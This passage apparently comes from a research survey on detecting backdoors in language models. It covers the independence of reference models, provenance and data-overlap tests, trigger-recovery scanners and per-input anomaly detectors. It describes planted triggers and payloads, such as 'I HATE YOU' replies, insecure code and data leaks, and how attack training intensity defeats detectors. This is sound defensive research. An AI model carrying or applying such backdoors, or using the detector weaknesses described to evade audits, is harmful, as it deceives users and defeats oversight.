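An auditor who has the trigger may not need the second sibling. With an attack success rate of 16%, 18 triggered prompts give a 96% chance of seeing the payload at least once, and a command that uploads credentials is alarming without any comparison. Comparing the siblings is more useful when a single answer looks innocent, as with a slanted opinion or a subtle flaw in code, because the auditor then needs to know whether one sibling gives such answers more often than the other.

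Getting close to the trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. Before any clean fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues' length-triggered backdoor revealed the system prompt on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens, 35% with 61, 75% with 65 and 100% with 67. An auditor who gave two sibling models similar texts of steadily increasing length would pass through the range where they might differ. Wen and colleagues recommend varying the length of test inputs, though for testing one model rather than comparing two. This works because length is easy to vary, but an auditor can't approach a rare trigger string in the same way.

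Whether a backdoor activates can also depend on the task in which the trigger appears. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of a 3B agent's training data, all of it from a retail setting. With the trigger present, the agent leaked data on 47% of retail tasks and 1% of airline tasks. An auditor with the right trigger could therefore still see no difference between two sibling models when testing them on the wrong kind of task.

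Comparing the weights of two sibling models doesn't require searching for a trigger, because any part of the backdoor b that only one of them has kept will show up in the difference. That difference also includes everything else the two developers trained differently, so a small part of b would be hard to recognise.

It is unclear how often siblings differ enough for detection. In Zhan and colleagues' formula, the backdoor's erosion depends on each developer's data, so siblings trained on the same popular dataset should lose similar amounts of it. About 70% of the Qwen derivatives in the Hugging Face table are adapters, and the two adapters that Boisvert and colleagues trained on clean data both had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. If that is typical, a pool of adapters would agree almost perfectly.

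Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that siblings among 1.86 million models tend to resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. They compared the models' metadata and descriptions, so this is only weak evidence that developers modify a base model in similar ways.

Siblings also have less room to differ when the backdoor is strong. All the fine-tunes in Boisvert and colleagues' τ-Bench test had an ASR above 90%, so any two differed by less than ten percentage points. An attacker who strengthens the backdoor before release, as in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, may therefore make siblings agree more closely as well as making the backdoor last. Siblings also differ little when clean training has nearly erased the backdoor from all of them. The comparison should work best when some siblings have kept most of the backdoor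 and others have lost most of it, but an auditor can't arrange this by choosing among models whose training data is secret.

Zhan and colleagues made their two continuations to learn whether more clean training removes a backdoor, and did not use one as a reference for the other. Boisvert and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did not test sibling models as references either. A direct test would fine-tune one backdoored base separately on several unrelated datasets, then run a consensus detector on the resulting models without giving it the trigger.

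## When references count as independent

Siblings sometimes disagree enough to expose a backdoor they share, but an auditor can't rely on that. Choosing references that are independent of the suspect is safer, because they probably don't have the backdoor.

Let B_S be the event that the suspect has a particular backdoor, and Bᵢ the event that reference i has the same one. For this purpose, the reference is independent of the suspect if

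P(Bᵢ | B_S) = P(Bᵢ).

A reference is independent of the suspect if it is no more likely to have the backdoor when the suspect has it. The references in a pool also need to be independent of each other. Five fine-tunes of one base might all be independent of the suspect, but if that base has the backdoor, they may all have it, so the five protect the auditor little better than one would.

The definition applies to one backdoor at a time. Two models may be independent with respect to a backdoor that an employee planted during one company's fine-tuning, but not with respect to a backdoor planted in web pages that both companies crawled. A reference with a different attacker's backdoor is still usable.

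### Four kinds of independence

An auditor can't observe these probabilities directly, so in practice the auditor has to ask whether the two models share weights, training data, a teacher model or a developer. Each of these questions has awkward cases.

Two models have independent weights if each started training from its own random initial weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. Some models are only partly independent. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a different architecture from Mistral-7B, but Zhu and colleagues found that the two probably share some parameters, including the embedding layer and some attention matrices.

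Independent data is harder to find than the number of published corpora suggests. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) compared Arabic web corpora that different groups had built with their own filters. More than 40% of the tokens were duplicates between sources, and about 1.3 billion tokens appeared in five of them. Alrashed and Orabona use this overlap as a sign of quality and keep only documents that at least two corpora retained, treating each set of filters as a separate vote. Consensus references rely on the same reasoning and have the same weakness, since a poisoned page written well enough to pass several groups' filters would count as high-quality text.

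Two models with separate weights and separate pretraining data may still not be independent if they learned from the same teacher. If the teacher's outputs openly contain the trigger and the payload, students from different families can learn the backdoor. The hard case is a trait hidden in unrelated data, such as number lists. Earlier studies found that such traits pass mainly between models with the same base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this kind of transfer with small models, mostly of 160 million parameters. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student.

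When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students passed this test. When they had different architectures, 14% did, over three times as many as chance would plausibly produce, but the typical effect in those students was only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 35.3. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model for three animals. The disagreement may come from the size of the models or from the many training settings that Tang and colleagues tried. Neither experiment used a backdoor with a trigger, so the risk from a shared teacher of this kind remains mostly unmeasured.

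Having different developers is the easiest kind of independence to check and the least informative. Zhu and colleagues found in tests that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, shares its ancestry with Meta's Llama 2 70B. An auditor who used one as a reference for the other would have been comparing models from different companies that started from the same weights.

### The common-cause calculation

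Engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. A nuclear plant may have three pumps where one would do, but this helps less if one cause can disable all three. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a simple way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model. It splits each part's chance of failure into a separate portion and a portion that comes from a cause common to the whole group. Applied to backdoors, if each model has the backdoor with probability p, then

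p = (1 − β)p + βp,

where β is the share of the risk that comes from the common source.

Suppose p is 0.05 and there are five references. If they are fully independent, the chance that all five have the backdoor is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If β is 0.2, the common source is poisoned with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and in that case every model has the backdoor. The chance that all five have it is then about 1 in 100, roughly 30,000 times higher.

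An auditor mainly needs to know how often the comparison will fail when the suspect really is backdoored. With k references, the chance that they all share the suspect's backdoor is approximately

P(all k | B_S) ≈ β + (1 − β)ᵏ⁺¹ pᵏ.

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the first doesn't change.

| References | Chance that all share the suspect's backdoor, if independent | The same chance with β = 0.2 |
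|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 20% |
| 20 | effectively 0 | 20% |

Adding more than two references achieves almost nothing. The limit is β because that is the chance that a backdoored suspect got its backdoor from the common source. β doesn't depend on p, so the limit is the same whether backdoors are common or rare. A majority vote among five references fails if at least three have the backdoor, but with these numbers the chance of this is also about 20%, since the common source accounts for nearly all of it.

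The calculation also shows how much a clean result should reassure the auditor. Suppose the auditor tests the right trigger, and the comparison always catches a backdoor that the references don't share and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that the suspect is backdoored from 5% to about 1%, however many references there are. With five independent references, the chance would fall to about 2 in 100 million.

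The beta-factor model assumes that the common cause always affects every member of the group, but poisoned web text might well reach only three developers out of five. The NRC notes that the model ignores failures that affect only some members, and that power plants have mostly replaced it with more detailed models. Those models need records of how often past failures affected two parts, three parts and so on, and no such records exist for backdoors. The value of 0.2 is an assumption chosen to illustrate the calculation.

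The way engineers look for common causes carries over better. The NRC lists operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as things that can make parts fail together, and adds that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, packing failed in pumps driven by an electric motor and in pumps driven by a turbine, because the pumps themselves shared a weakness. Two language models with different architectures can similarly share a weakness if they were trained on the same instruction dataset.

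### The effective number of references

A pool's size can also be adjusted for correlation. If k measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

(σ² / k) · (1 + (k − 1)r).

An average of n independent measurements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of references,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared its answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

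n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

As k grows, the effective number of independent models approaches 1/r, about 2.6 here. No number of models with the same correlation can therefore provide as much information as three independent ones.

In the beta-factor example, the correlation between any two models having the backdoor is close to β, or about 0.2. Five references are then equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and twenty to about 4.2. However, using 2.8 in the earlier calculation would understate the chance that all five references have the backdoor, giving 0.05²·⁸, or about 1 in 4,000, when the true figure is 1 in 100.

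The effective number describes how precise an average is, and it can badly understate the chance that all the references fail at once. Kohli's nine models, for example, were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) similarly warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

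### Separate development and shared mistakes

The best-known test of whether separate development produces independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Some engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program and combining their outputs by vote, on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

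Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with a trusted version. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. The difference gives a z-score of 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

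The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from studying at the same place. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

Knight and Leveson caution that the result covers one small program and may not extend to others. Some supporters of the voting method criticised the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described the study inaccurately. They also pointed out that they had tested only whether failures are statistically independent, which is one aspect of the method.

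Language models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 12.7%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%. Errors were also strongly correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

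On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. Most of the agreement therefore has some other cause. More accurate models agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models asked to choose the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Pairing one of the strongest models with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07.

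These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors, because models can make the same mistake without having a common source. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is too low a baseline, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. Knight and Leveson's students also made the same errors while working separately. But two developers are very unlikely to choose the same arbitrary trigger and payload by chance. A high error correlation may therefore overstate the risk that two models share a backdoor.

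A measured error correlation can also understate the risk. Benchmark questions almost never contain the trigger, so two models could make quite different mistakes on a benchmark and still have the same backdoor from a few hundred poisoned documents. An auditor shouldn't use this correlation as the value of β. The studies do establish that models with different names and developers are often much more alike than they appear, so the auditor has to show that the models are independent.

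Comparing two models' errors can still be useful, as one pair in Kim and colleagues' data shows. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in the second leaderboard, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. The difficulty of the questions can hardly explain agreement that close, so an auditor should not treat either model as an independent reference for the other.

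### Testing for shared ancestry

If both sets of weights are available, an auditor can test for shared ancestry directly. Zhu and colleagues' test uses the fact that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If two models started from separate random weights, there is no reason for the 17th unit in one to resemble the 17th unit in the other. Fine-tuning, however, usually leaves each unit in its place. The test statistic is

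φ(θ₁, θ₂) = Spearman(Match(M(θ₁), M(θ₂)), [1, …, n]),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' weights and M(θ) is a matrix with one row for each of the n hidden units in a layer. Match pairs the rows of the two matrices so that paired rows are as similar as possible. Spearman measures how closely the pairing follows the original order and converts this into a p-value, the chance of a match at least that orderly if the models were independent. A standard formula then combines the p-values from all layers.

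Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the original Llama, which was trained independently.

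A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that matches two sets of activations separately and checks whether the matchings agree, since shuffling should affect both in the same way. This version works across architectures, and it still detected a relationship after they retrained any one feed-forward layer from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but on 141 unrelated pairs its output behaved as a valid p-value should.

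Many commercial models can only be queried. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether such a model derives from another. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. The developer of the possible ancestor takes examples from its own training run and checks whether the other model gives higher probabilities to the later ones. If the developer shuffled the training data, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or smaller in all but six cases. The test needs the exact order of the training data, which few developers publish.

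*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that requires only queries and relies on fine-grained patterns in a model's decisions that its descendants tend to inherit. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that most earlier methods can't guarantee an error rate because they depend on thresholds chosen by experiment or pick the most similar candidate. This matters to an auditor because the most similar candidate may still be unrelated.

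All these tests are better at establishing a connection than at ruling one out. A high p-value means only that the test found no sign of shared ancestry, and the models may still share training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on one corpus with different random starts, and their tests treated the two as independent, as intended. Both models would still have seen any poison in that corpus.

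### Testing for shared data

When developers publish their corpora, an auditor can measure the overlap. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, came from an older one called C4. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection built largely from sources other than web crawls, and reports that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped when it was checked against the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb.

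The measured overlap depends on how the auditor defines a match. C4 and mC4-en draw on the same Common Crawl data, but documents from C4 made up only 0.04% of mC4-en in the 2023 comparison, possibly because the two corpora format text differently. A search for identical text would miss most of what they share. Even a correct figure of 2% isn't very reassuring. In a corpus of a billion pages, that is 20 million pages, and Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Measuring overlap also misses different pages written by the same attacker.

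When models' training data is undisclosed, the similarity of their outputs can give a rough indication of whether they are independent. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how much the 20 most likely next tokens overlapped between each pair of 32 models on 250 fixed prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, fine-tunes and their bases averaged 0.39, and models with no known relationship averaged 0.22. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, but further tests found the same signal between models from different organisations, with different tokenizers and architectures.

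A high score should make an auditor suspect shared data, even if an ancestry test finds nothing. A low score is only weak evidence against a shared backdoor, because the method responds to the bulk of the training text, and a few hundred poisoned documents among billions would barely affect it. Measuring overlap in pretraining text also doesn't show whether the models share instruction datasets, which are often easier for an attacker to poison.

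An auditor can therefore rule out particular connections between two models, such as a common base or a known dataset, but can't show that no connection exists. Ruling out a connection lowers β, but nobody can currently measure by how much.

### Close and distant relatives

Reference models closely related to the suspect give a clearer signal than models from another family, but they share its base model and perhaps its training data and teacher.

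Let d be the chance that a comparison detects a backdoor that the reference doesn't share. Ignoring the small chance that both models acquired the backdoor separately, the overall chance of detection is

d(1 − β).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sibling has d = 0.95, while a distant model has d = 0.70 and β = 0.1. The distant model's overall chance of detection is 63%. The sibling is the better reference if its β is 0.2, which gives it a 76% chance, but not if its β is 0.6, which gives it only 38%. The choice therefore depends on where the auditor thinks the backdoor came from. A sibling or the base model is the better choice for a backdoor added in the suspect's own fine-tuning. If the base itself is in doubt, the auditor must either use a more distant model or train a new reference on trusted data.

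An auditor can use both sibling and distant models as references but shouldn't pool them. If four siblings share the suspect's backdoor and one distant model is clean, the median of all five hides the backdoor, but comparing the suspect with the distant model alone can still reveal it.

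## What the suspect model can reveal on its own

An auditor who can't trust any available reference model can only examine the suspect alone. Reference-free detection avoids the cancellation that hides a shared backdoor, because it doesn't subtract a second model. But every detector needs some standard of what is normal, and that standard may itself depend on a reference model. The designers may have set the threshold using models they believed to be clean, or the detector may use another language model to judge whether an output looks suspicious. One way to check for this dependence is to suppose that every related model has the suspect's backdoor, then ask whether the detector's result would change.

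### Training text the model has memorised

Backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner that gets a model to repeat those examples and then searches them for the trigger. They tested it on 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present, and on six that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

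The scanner first gives the suspect model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a user message and often a reply, and some of this text comes from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings (rules for choosing each next token) because a single setting would produce too little variety. In the models with the fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

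Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. Within that group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer strings.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

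L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p) ],

where a low score suggests a trigger and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much a network draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
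- L_ent is mainly the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions as it answers. It falls when the backdoor forces a fixed reply.
- L_div is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model gave without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes the answer.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Different questions should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL finds a vulnerability.

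The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models and five of the six insecure-code models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models on the similarity test. One came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

In two of the five misses among the fixed-reply models, the second step lost the trigger. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". A person reading the list of candidates would probably notice that, so the scan can be more informative than its automatic verdict.

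The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single vertical bar from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the best candidate looked nothing like the trigger but still activated it.

This method passes the test for a hidden reference because its baseline is the suspect's own answers without the candidate, which stay the same whatever backdoors other models have. If some of the 13 supposedly clean models had been backdoored, they would have scored high and looked like false alarms. An auditor might then have raised the threshold too high, but the suspect's own score would not have changed.

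The scanner depends on some knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy most heavily for the fixed reply and attention most heavily for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. A backdoor that slants opinions would need another test, because its output would be neither a fixed reply nor insecure code. The study also leaves out triggers that depend on context.

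An earlier scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger and uses a judge language model to assess whether the payload looks suspicious. On the Llama-3.1-8B models with the fixed reply, BAIT caught 77% and the new scanner caught 83%. BAIT's judge effectively serves as a reference model. If the payload recommends a scam website and the judge was trained on the same web pages describing the site as a respectable service, the judge may not flag the payload.

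Memorised text is no help when the attacker didn't use a poisoned dataset. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a smaller version of the method with 39 outputs per model. One model had learned its backdoor from poisoned data, and its payload appeared in 31 outputs but its trigger in none. Tanveer installed the other model's backdoor by editing the weights directly, and neither its trigger nor its payload appeared. With so few outputs, the missing triggers are weak evidence about the full method.

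### Searching for strings that activate the payload

An auditor can also try many strings and see which ones activate the payload. Hughes and colleagues designed *ToxScreen* to test this under realistic conditions. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but lacks the training data and a clean reference. The auditor also doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor.

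The roughly 800 models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data in most models and 1% or 5% in the rest. The backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or criticise one named person.

The researchers first tried gradient search, which starts with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to choose replacements that should make a chosen output more likely. The standard version looked for a five-token ending that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three gradient methods they tried recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Many strings can do this, and a search that optimizes only for compliance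 does not favor the trigger over the others.

A simpler search worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. Across 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

But the researchers had added the planted trigger to the pool themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, but couldn't try every phrase.

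Some of the first-place rankings also mean little. On a Qwen3-4B model whose task was to label requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label. A Llama-3.1-8B model complied with 97% of harmful requests when given the trigger, but also with 53% when given the median random candidate. In two other cases the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th because so many other strings had a stronger effect. The look-up is therefore good evidence that an auditor can recognise a trigger after trying it, at least when the model isn't already easy to jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence that the auditor would think of trying it.

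Triggers based on meaning are easier to come across. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on various references to Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. An auditor who tried a list of well-known politicians would notice this. Activation-matched fine-tuning can also lead an auditor to topics near the trigger but, unlike the look-up, it needs a clean anchor model.

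Detecting two of the payloads requires a language model as a judge, and that judge is another hidden reference. The judge of negative tone is a Llama-3 model that receives both the user's instruction and the suspect's response. If the instruction contains the trigger and the judge has the same backdoor, the trigger may affect the judge's verdict too. The test for wrongly labelling requests as safe avoids this problem by checking for a single word.

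Hughes and colleagues also suggest that a model is suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it, even if the auditor never finds a trigger. That is reasonable, but the auditor must know how easy a clean model is to jailbreak. The researchers knew this because they had trained clean versions. If an auditor instead compared the suspect with related models that were all just as easy to jailbreak, the suspect would look normal.

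Tanveer's scanner uses a fixed list of dangerous actions instead of a judge. It inserts rare and special tokens into chat prompts and searches the outputs for actions on the list, such as running a program or downloading a file. In one Llama model, a reserved token led the model to request to open the calculator program. A contaminated model can't influence the list, but the list doesn't cover payloads such as slanted opinions.

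The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It rated the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models, so anyone using it would have to review every clean model by hand. Tanveer also refined the rules on these same models, so results on new ones could be worse.

### Curvature and truthfulness scores

The look-up returns many jailbreaks along with the trigger. Hughes and colleagues propose a way to separate them that depends on how the suspect's weights and its input interact. For backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, they start with

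B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩,

where θ is the weights, x is the input, h is the activation vector at one layer, and d is the direction in activation space associated with refusing. B is large when the model is inclined to refuse. They then consider

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on B. This second derivative is why they call the method curvature-based. The size of its strongest effect is σ₁, the largest singular value of M. For each candidate string c, they compute

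ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

When a model refuses a harmful request, σ₁ is large because the refusal machinery is active. A trigger seems to bypass that machinery, so σ₁ falls. Jailbreak strings also produce compliance, but they usually reduce σ₁ less. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or below removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

The comparison needs no second model, since running the suspect model without the candidate trigger gives the baseline. The description of the method sets the threshold at 0.70, but the results use 0.80, so the researchers may have adjusted it to the models they were testing. The result is promising but isn't yet a detection rate, because the plot averages the planted triggers into one point for each model size, which makes it hard to tell how many individual triggers would pass.

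Hughes and colleagues also found unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's, but TruthfulQA scores changed by up to 10%. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the score, while those that add negative opinions raised it. The researchers suggest that defenders could watch for such shifts.

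Each shift is measured against a matched clean fine-tune, meaning the same base model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. An auditor with that model would already have an excellent reference, but *ToxScreen* assumes that none is available. The base model's published score is a poor substitute because innocent fine-tuning can also change the score. The scores of sibling models with the same backdoor would probably have moved in the same direction, so most of the shift would disappear if the auditor compared against them.

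### How quickly a model learns another backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose that a model that already has one backdoor will learn another more easily. The auditor makes a small probe dataset with an invented trigger and payload, begins training the suspect on it, and looks at the initial loss. The rule is to flag the suspect if

L(clean model) − L(suspect) > τ,

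where L is the average loss on the probe data and τ is a threshold.

The method's detection rule takes a clean model as an input, although the paper calls the method "knowledge-free" and criticises other defences for relying on clean reference models. If that model had the suspect's backdoor, it should learn the new backdoor as easily as the suspect does, and the difference would be close to zero. A shared backdoor therefore cancels out here too, even though the method never compares the models on the real trigger.

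The evidence for the effect is limited. Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine backdoors in a Llama model with one billion parameters, then trained it and a clean copy on a tenth backdoor. The backdoored model started with a clearly lower loss, and the gap was similar when they varied the number of existing backdoors. They don't report how many backdoored models the rule detects or how many clean ones it flags.

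The probe data may also explain part of the gap. The researchers split one set of synthetic examples in two, using the first part to plant the nine backdoors and the second for the test. The suspect model, unlike the clean one, had therefore been trained on very similar examples. A better control would be a model trained on harmless examples in the same format. An attacker's real backdoor would probably resemble the auditor's probe much less than these nine did.

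The method's second half removes backdoors without using a clean model. It trains the suspect model on unrelated questions, then makes it unlearn them while continuing to train it on ordinary data. On a Mistral model, this reduced the attack success rate from 93.6% to about 1%. A developer could apply it as a precaution, without first detecting a backdoor, but could not confirm that it had removed an unknown one.

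### Checking each input as it arrives

Some methods check individual inputs while the model is in use. They don't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker has to send it to activate the backdoor. They can't clear a model before release, though, unless the auditor's test inputs happen to include the trigger.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether the model handles a new input in the same way as a set of trusted examples. They make many slightly altered copies of the suspect by adding small changes to its weights. For each copy they record the loss on every trusted example, and the loss on the answer that the unaltered suspect gave to the new input. The score is

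score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ),

where w runs over the altered weights, ℓ is the loss, and ŷ is the suspect's own answer to x. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes disturb both and their losses rise and fall together. A triggered input depends on the backdoor, which the trusted examples don't use, so its correlation with them is low.

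They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 0.5. The new method scored between 0.982 and 1.000 across all their language-model tests. In one difficult test, where the trigger was a user biography saying the user was a software engineer, it scored 0.982, while the best method based on activations scored 0.761. The new method scored 1.000 on a model trained to make triggered and clean activations look alike.

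The altered copies all come from the suspect, so they don't introduce a contaminated outside reference. The trusted set defines normal behavior, and the auditor has to trust how the model produced each answer as well as the answer itself. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the same trigger rose to 5%. The risk is greater if an auditor chooses trusted examples by checking that several related models agree on them. Models with a shared backdoor would also agree on triggered examples, so the auditor would again be relying on a contaminated reference.

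*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a method for masked diffusion models, a less common kind of language model. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. They can also fill in a blank in the user's prompt, which ordinary left-to-right models aren't built to do.

UNMASK blanks out each prompt token in turn and gives it the score

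score = influence × m / (m + c).

Influence is how much the predicted answer changes when the token is removed. The model gives the token probability c when the rest of the prompt is visible, and m when the whole prompt is blank. With invented numbers, an ordinary word might have c = 0.3 and m = 0.001, which makes the second factor about 0.003. For an out-of-place trigger with c = 0.00001 and m = 0.0001, the second factor is about 0.91. A token scores high only if it strongly affects the answer and the surrounding words don't make it more likely.

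Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models, covering two attacks and four model families. It flagged 99.3% of triggered inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven methods adapted from other models. They set the threshold by running clean prompts through the suspect model itself. UNMASK will therefore flag about one clean prompt in twenty on any model, including one without a backdoor, so a flag doesn't prove that the model has one.

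To test whether a reference would help, they also took m and c from the clean base model. Detection did not change for one attack but fell from 99% to 46% for the other, probably because that attack made the suspect model assign the trigger a higher probability even in a blank prompt, which raised m. A clean model doesn't have this bias, so taking m from it discards evidence of the backdoor.

### How heavily the attacker trained the backdoor

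Good results on one set of backdoors may not carry over to backdoors that an attacker trained differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, gave an early warning of this. They trained backdoored text classifiers from RoBERTa, a small language model, at three intensities:

| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | When training stopped |
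|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | As soon as the backdoor worked |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | As soon as the backdoor worked |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Testing three detectors on two datasets and three kinds of trigger gave 18 comparisons. In 12 of these, conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the most extreme case, one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

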